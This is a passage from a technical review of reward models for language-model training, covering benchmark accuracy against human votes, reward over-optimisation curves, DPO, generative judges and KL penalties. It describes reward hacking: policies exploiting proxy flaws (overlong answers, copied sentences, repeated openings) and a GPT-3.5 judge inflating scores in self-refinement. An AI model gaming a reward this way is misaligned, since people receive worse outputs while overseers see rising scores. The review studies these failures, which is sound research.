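The smallest new model scores lower on RewardBench than every older reward model in the table, but it agrees with human votes more often than any of them does. A RewardBench score is therefore a poor guide to agreement with people, at least among models that already do well on the benchmark.

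Many RewardBench pairs have an intended right answer, such as working code against code with a bug, or a refusal against compliance with a dangerous request, while a PPE label is one user's choice between two competent answers. Three people whom Zhou and colleagues asked to judge a sample of RewardBench pairs matched its labels 74.8% of the time on helpfulness and 89.1% on harmlessness. A model that scores 95% reproduces the labels better than those people did. That may be a merit where the label is objectively right and the people missed a bug, but it isn't evidence that the model agrees with human preference.

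Similar training may also have inflated the older scores together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or were trained on very similar data.

The newer models closed much of the gap between the two columns, which is 31 points for INF-ORM-70B and 18 for the best new model. The 79.8% needs some caution, however, because the new models were trained on more than 40 public sources of preference data, and Frick and colleagues warn that their benchmark could leak into training data.

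### Models and judges in 2026

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models with more recent human votes. On held-out votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with people 57.3–70.8% of the time, depending on the domain. Its PPE score of 70.6% is near the top of that range. Arena's own reward model, which has a 32-billion-parameter base and was trained on over five million human preference pairs, reached 71.5–87.5%. Some domains had as few as 120 votes, so individual figures could be off by about eight points. Even so, training on many human choices of the right kind seems to help considerably.

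Li and colleagues also used both reward models to rank 18 recent language models in coding, mathematics and a mixture of specialist subjects. Rankings from Arena's model had correlations of 0.85–0.87 with the site's public leaderboards, while those from the Skywork model had correlations of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25. Skywork's older Gemma model showed the opposite pattern on PPE, where it predicted single votes poorly but ranked language models very well. The recent language models may be closer in quality, which would make errors less likely to cancel out.

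A new architecture has not by itself raised agreement with human votes. Wang and colleagues' two models score 62.5% and 63.0% on PPE, about the same as reward models from 2024, although they do much better on RMB.

General-purpose language models can also act as judges, and the current ones are far from perfect predictors:

- In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each matched 75% of the labels on 40 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.
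- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell which answer suits a particular person. Gemini 3 Flash, the best frontier model tested, stayed below 76% in every domain.
- *LLMAdBench* (2026) concerns advertising in answers, and allows a tie as a third choice. The best judges without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, reached 48% and 50%, where guessing would give 33%.

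These tasks differ too much to give a single current figure for judges. The advertising study does show that adding judges helps little. Five of its eight judges agreed with one another more than with the other three, and a majority vote of all eight did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

### What disagreement between people excuses

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, no reward model can agree with all of them. Zhou and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on 70% of helpfulness pairs and 86% of harmlessness pairs. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses on 45.6% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements per pair.

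A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 82% of people prefer the same answer on every pair. Two people chosen at random will agree about 70% of the time, but a model that always picks the popular answer will match a single person 82% of the time and the majority of three people about 91% of the time. The model looks better than a person only because researchers compare it with a less noisy target.

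Studies commonly compare a model's agreement with the majority vote to individual annotators' agreement with each other. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model scored higher on this comparison, but cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that when raters disagree, pooling their labels often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people. It therefore compares judges with a matched human baseline at different levels of rater consensus.

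The ceiling is lower when the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. If people were unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%, they would again agree 70% of the time overall, but no model could exceed 70% on single votes. A model that scored 61% on such data would be wrong on more than a fifth of the unanimous pairs, even though its score looks respectable. It would get half of the split pairs right by chance, which accounts for 30 points, so only 31 of a possible 40 points would come from the unanimous pairs.

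Disagreement among annotators can explain a model's errors only on pairs where they split, so the most informative test uses pairs on which they all agree. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4, whose scores supply RMB's labels. When all three annotators chose the same answer, GPT-4 agreed with them on 97.6% of harmlessness pairs but only 84.7% of helpfulness pairs.

RMB scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark's labels come from GPT-4. Human annotators matched those labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. These figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators worked from lists of criteria that language models had written. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 89.3% on RMB, so it agrees with GPT-4 more often than the annotators did.

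### Which measures predicted a better policy?

Frick and colleagues tested whether any of these measures predicts what happens when developers use a reward model for training. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used each of nine reward models to build a set of preference pairs. The winner in each pair was the answer that the reward model scored highest, and the loser was an answer from a randomly chosen rank. The chosen ranks were the same for all nine models. The researchers trained one policy on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs without further use of the reward model.

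The policies then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing. The table shows the outcome and the results on the harder PPE prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Correlation of rankings | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
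| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The policy before this training scored 1178, with a 95% confidence interval from 1168 to 1187. Training with the last four reward models therefore did not measurably improve the policy. The gap between the top and bottom of the table means that users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time.

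Accuracy on human votes predicted the outcome best. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted it less well, and RewardBench scores were negatively related to the outcome. The correlation between rankings had almost no predictive value, probably because DPO needs the right winner in each pair, and errors that cancel in a ranking still produce wrong training labels. A reward model's results in its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average did, and using them raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

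Nine models is a small sample for such conclusions. The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between its measures and the outcome, but with nine points the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measure and category, so the best combination will look better than it is. They used only one starting policy and one training method.

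Other experiments agree in part. Liu and colleagues used four reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Human judges preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 51% of the time when it was trained with the least accurate reward model, and 80% of the time with each of the two most accurate. The least accurate reward model gave the highest scores during training, which is another reason not to compare raw scores between models. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five answers, and found that best-of-*n* accuracy generally predicted the quality of the choices better than pairwise accuracy did.

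*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench. Low scores on it roughly predicted poor results with PPO, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Benchmark accuracy may help to rule out bad reward models but not to choose among decent ones. None of these experiments tested reward scores as a guide to annotation, where a wrong label stays in the dataset.

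### Where the errors fall

RM-Bench pairs an answer that is better in substance with a worse one and varies their style. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the worse answer has it in hard pairs. The accuracies below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 71.0% | 92.4% | 75.2% | 45.5% |
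| InternLM2-20B | 72.1% | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 74.4% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The top two rows have almost the same average, but LDL-Reward relies much more on style, a spurious feature here. The best new models have reduced this weakness but not removed it, and they have other weaknesses too. On RewardBench 2, the Llama 8B model scores 98.4% in the Focus category but 66.2% on judging whether an answer follows precise instructions.

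Agreement also depends on subject matter. On RMB, even the best models' accuracy varied widely across kinds of harmful request. In scenarios related to sex, some exceeded 70% accuracy and others fell below chance, and all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. Among the top ten models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57.

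A reward model's average accuracy depends on the mix of pairs in a team's data. If 45% of the pairs were like RM-Bench's easy ones, 45% had matching styles and 10% were hard, LDL-Reward would be about 80% accurate overall, even though it would choose the worse answer more often than the better one on the hard pairs.

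## What happens to human preference as a reward score is pushed higher?

Optimising answers for a reward score usually makes them better at first. As the score rises further, the gains shrink, and in many experiments quality eventually falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers often call this an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues measured the pattern and fitted formulas to it, and several later experiments use their design.

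### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs that their 6-billion-parameter gold model had labelled. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold reward rose at first, then fell.

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, *d* = √KL:

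$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *R* is the gold reward gained over the starting policy, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains fade. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying many shapes, not by deriving them, so a good fit alone would prove little. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

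Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best-of-*n* curve behaves:

| Answers drawn (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2, or 4 nats, and returns to zero at *d* = 4, or 16 nats. The curve is flat near its peak, so a team that drew 1,000 answers instead of 147 would lose very little. A team that drew 60,000 would get answers about as good as the best of 4, despite drawing 15,000 times as many, and could not tell from the proxy reward alone that anything had gone wrong.

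With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gold reward does not return to zero until 54.6 nats. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gain, and more to reach the same decline. Training can change a policy's wording in ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting either reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

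The KL values in the table for best-of-*n* sampling come from the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. To derive it, let *u* be the share of the policy's possible answers that rank below a given answer by proxy reward. For a single random answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its probability density is *nu*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, averaged over best-of-*n* answers. This equals log *n* + (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, which is −1/*n*, giving the formula.

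The derivation assumes that no two draws produce the same answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper limit. Its example is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. More draws can at most make the policy always give the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at *n* = 1,000. The formula is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the likeliest answer is much smaller than 1. Long, open-ended answers probably meet this condition for moderate *n*, but answers to a question like "Who is the president of South Africa?", which invites a single name, do not.

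### Larger proxies, more labels, larger policies

Larger proxies gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Both best-of-*n* coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy while β shrank as proxies grew, so larger proxies gave similar initial gains but stayed useful for longer.

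More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To check whether these proxies just needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues made four passes over the same data, which changed nothing, whereas one pass over four times as much data helped substantially. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data.

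Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

The formulas also suggest how much a team would gain by collecting fresh labels as the policy changes. Suppose the policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, and the team trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each stage. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by β*d* log *k*. There is little evidence for either assumption, and the prediction must fail once the stages become very short. Still, it suggests that new labels help most when *d* is large.

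### Noise alone cannot cause a decline

Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward comes from selection. Let *X* be an answer's true reward and *Z* an error independent of it, both normally distributed with mean zero, and let the proxy reward be *S* = *X* + *Z*. The best prediction of *X* from *S* is a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of *X* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Since *Z* is independent of *X*, that covariance is just the variance of *X*:

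$$E[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, the slope is one half, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected true reward of 5. A very high score is probably due in part to a positive error, so the true reward falls short of it. This shortfall, called regressional Goodhart, grows with the score.

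But the expected true reward in this example still rose, from 2 to 5. The slope is a ratio of variances and can't be negative, so choosing answers with higher scores always raises the expected true reward. Because their gold reward fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have been of some other kind. One possibility is that errors were occasionally enormous, in which case the very highest scores would be almost entirely error and the true reward of those answers would fall back towards the average.

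They think it more likely that the proxy fails on answers unlike its training data, which they call extremal Goodhart. For example, it might reward length far past the point where it helps. In other experiments with the same setup, they saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable. They think noise mostly lowers α, and failures on unfamiliar answers account for most of β.

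A small constructed case shows how such failures can stay hidden until someone optimises. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, with a feature the proxy overrates | 1% | −1 | 2 |

If we draw pairs of different answers from this policy, the proxy ranks 96% of them correctly. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.83. Best-of-*n* sampling nevertheless does this:

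| *n* | Chance of choosing the bad answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.87 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.85 |

At first, drawing more answers mostly replaces plain answers with good ones. After that, there is little left to gain, and each further draw is another chance of getting the bad answer. Only a handful of pairs in a test set of a few hundred would include the bad answer, so this proxy would score very well on a benchmark.

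Optimising a flawed proxy does not always lower answer quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true reward. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly despite its wrong scores, so best-of-*n* sampling can do no harm. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. In Gans's model, RLHF makes high-reward answers exponentially more likely, which raises welfare if the reward is aligned with true quality and can amplify the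 error if it is not.

### Training directly on preferences

DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, so there is no separate reward score for the policy to exploit. Yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which have different loss functions. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven limits on how far the policy could move. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

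For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the KL limit was loose, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-*n* formula, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about equally well.

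Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether controlling length would prevent the decline. They added a published length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but the decline remained and may have become worse. At small KL divergences, the corrected policy lost to the uncorrected one on the ordinary win rate but did better once the comparison allowed for length. Length was evidently only one of several features that the policy could exaggerate. It mattered most for weak models and under tight limits on KL divergence, perhaps because a model with little room to change learns the simplest features first.

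They attribute this to preference pairs leaving most of the policy undetermined. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much training has raised its probability relative to the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The loss is lowest when the policy favours A and B equally. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that always answers C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability onto answers that no annotator has seen. In a small simulated task with a single labelled pair, this happened with all three methods.

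Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs also had no discernible relationship with the win rate.

### Judges that write their verdicts

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they give their verdict as text, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied the effects of using such models to train a policy on creative writing, which has no right answer to check.

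They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. The gold model then labelled about 21,000 more pairs, and they trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Some judges gave a verdict directly and others reasoned first. During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy learned from the resulting pair. No person checked any of these labels.

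The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained by direct judges reached a higher peak in the gold model's ratings. The average difference was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in five of the eight settings. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

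In one run, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had been trained on preferences reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. By the same step, a policy trained with the same judge before its preference training was rated higher, at 542. Training the judge for less time could also help. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

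Larger judges generally gave better results, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion one after about 320, while the smallest were still near their best when the run ended. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, but they measured KL divergence rather than training steps, so the two results may be compatible.

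The comparison between kinds of judge is less secure than the result of seven out of eight suggests. The gold model is a direct judge from the same family, so it may share the direct judges' preferences. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. When Raychev and colleagues asked another, larger language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the direct judge's policy 42 times, close to an even split. They also found that in one setting 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. A judge that sees one pair at a time cannot detect this repetition, which a person reading several stories would notice at once.

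### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

None of these experiments gives a rule for how far to optimise with a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction *p* of the answers relevant. Annotators compare *M* pairs, and the policy may move at most *K* nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. However the policy uses the labels, its expected gain in true reward is then at most

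$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Ignoring constants, the gain grows as the square root of *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller. The proof treats the two limits separately.

The limit set by *K* comes from information theory. The starting policy's choice of answer does not depend on the rewards, so the reward of its answer is normally distributed. A standard inequality then implies that moving *K* nats away from this policy can raise the average reward by at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive *t*. This bound is smallest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

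The number of comparisons, *M*, limits the possible gain. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the highest of about 2*pM* normal draws, which on average lies no more than about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)) above the mean.

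Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit. Their method takes about √(2*M*) answers, compares every pair once, and chooses the highest-ranked relevant answer that the KL limit allows. Noisy labels change the constant but not the shape.

Suppose that 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt and a team has 300,000 comparisons. Then log(1 + 2*pM*) is 8.7, so the labels support a gain of at most 4.2σ, even if the policy moves more than 8.7 nats. With ten times as many comparisons, these figures would be 11.0 nats and 4.7σ. If the policy moves only 4 nats, the gain is at most 2.8σ with either dataset.

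The theorem explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the labels, so its average error is zero however strongly the policy optimises it. A neural network's estimates, however, can be consistently too high or too low for answers whose rewards the labels don't determine.

To test the growth with *M*, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, they recorded the highest gold reward that optimisation reached. They used both best-of-*n* sampling and a calculation that shifts probability smoothly towards high-scoring answers, as idealised reinforcement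 learning would. In some runs they added noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) by different growth rules when they used the smooth calculation:

| Proxy and labels | √log *M* | log *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
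| 4B, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all the reported runs, the predicted rule has an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but they distinguish much less well between √log *M* and log *M*. In the noisy runs with the smallest proxy, log *M* fits as well or very slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because log *M* rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √log *M* is almost a linear function of log *M*. Statistical tests do favour √log *M* for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Under either rule, each doubling past the first few thousand labels adds only a little more, so the choice between them matters little for planning.

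The theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Guided annotation breaks this assumption whenever it uses scores to select pairs, since the scores are estimates of the rewards. This could help. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of 300,001 answers in 300,000 comparisons, because earlier results decide each later match. Comparing every pair covers only 774 answers in about the same number of comparisons. The best of 300,001 normal draws lies about 4.6σ above the mean, and the best of 774 about 3.2σ. But a tournament run on biased scores would eliminate good answers early and never return to them. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, so their rule does not yet apply to a dataset that a reward model helped to select.

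### From gold models to people

All of the curves so far use a gold model to judge quality, which can mislead in either direction. If the gold and proxy models share a weakness, such as the bias towards lists that all of the reward models Eisenstein and colleagues tested seemed to have, the gold reward will keep rising as a policy exploits it, and the experiment will understate the harm to people. But strongly optimised answers are also unlike the gold model's training data, so some of the recorded decline may come from gold-model errors that the proxy did not learn and no person would make. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could make their setting unrepresentative. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with 79% of readers' votes on stories written by people, but nobody measured its agreement on the stories that the policies wrote after training.

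Evidence that human preference declines is older than the formulas. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers trained several policies against one reward model, varying the penalty on KL divergence so that some moved much further from the starting policy than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This finding matters most for guided annotation, because a team that used such a reward model to accept labels on a heavily optimised policy's answers would be wrong more than half the time.

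The reward models' ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this. On news summaries, the project's larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). (The over-optimisation test used an earlier version of the reward model, so the comparison is not exact.) Testing for a bias towards length did reveal one. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

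Moderate optimisation worked very well in the same project. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the post authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a policy ten times its size without that training. When Stiennon and colleagues instead optimised ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

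Labellers' choices can also be a flawed target. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), policies trained on 60,000 human comparisons learned to summarise by copying whole sentences from the text. Labellers rated these summaries highly, but the paper warns that the policies may have been exploiting labellers' simple rules of thumb. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labellers more closely and monitoring their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. Gold-model experiments can't detect this kind of over-optimisation because they assume the gold model's labels are correct.

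Quality can also diverge from a score without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a language model edited college application essays over five rounds, while another copy scored them from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. The researchers also hired 23 graders with humanities backgrounds, who used the same written criteria as the model. Three graders scored each essay, and no grader saw more than one essay from the same five-round run.

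With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores lagged well behind and fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were also rising at the end.

The gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones apparently came from shared context, not just from GPT-3.5 being a poor judge. When Pan and colleagues had it score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when editor and judge saw different amounts of the history. They suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way. The study covers only 23 original essays and two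 models that are now old, but it separates the effect of shared context from the quality of the judge, which few studies do.

The newest human evidence concerns the gentle start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small KL divergences, they prove that the gain is approximately

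$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B \cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

This has the same form as the best-of-*n* formula that Gao and colleagues found by trial, with *B* in place of −β. The coefficient *A* is √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the proxy. The first term is therefore the limit σ√(2*K*) from Aouad and colleagues, multiplied by that correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, moving 0.1 nats should raise human ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations. The coefficient *B* depends on the human ratings of items with extreme proxy scores. These ratings have little effect on the correlation, so two proxies with equal correlations can have different curves.

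Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including *B* cut the average error by 34% for summaries and 26% for translations, but only by 6% for stories, where the improvement may be due to chance. In a quarter to a half of the trials, the interval for *B* included zero, so Choi and colleagues could not tell from the ratings whether the curve bent at all. They also trained an actual policy with DPO, with a second reward model in place of human raters. This policy gained about half as much as the idealised reweighting did at the same KL divergence.

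The formula was checked against human ratings mainly up to 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers typically goes beyond that, to as much as 0.19 nats. The ratings therefore support the early rise of the curve, where the gain depends largely on how well the proxy correlates with human judgements. The evidence that human preference falls still comes from the much stronger optimisation of Reddit summaries in 2020 and from the essays that GPT-3.5 edited.

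## Do penalties and cautious scoring prevent over-optimisation?

Penalties and cautious scoring usually reduce over-optimisation, and in some experiments they have prevented it. They work best against errors on answers that the starting policy rarely gives, and against errors that differ from one reward model to the next. Neither corrects mistakes that the reward model learned from the preference labels.

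### The KL penalty

The most common restraint lowers an answer's reward according to how much more likely training has made that answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still includes it in the standard RLHF procedure. If π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and λ the weight of the penalty, an answer *y* to a prompt *x* earns

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

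With λ = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. The average penalty over the policy's answers is λ times the KL divergence.

The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the mistake multiplies the answer's weight by 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's errors and with 1/λ.

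In the three-answer example from the previous section, the starting policy gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and the proxy scores that answer above the good one. The result of training depends on the penalty weight:

| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the bad answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 4% | 0.66 |
| 0.65 | 0.29 | 7% | 0.69 |
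| 0.41 | 0.7 | 18% | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 52% | −0.05 |

A moderate penalty helps here, but the best weight depends on the true rewards, which a real team cannot see.

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would have done. At a given KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, the penalty raised the proxy reward but had no measurable effect on the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. This makes sense, because the penalised objective favours the highest proxy reward at each KL divergence and doesn't distinguish mistaken high scores from correct ones.

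Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO itself also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. This built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why.

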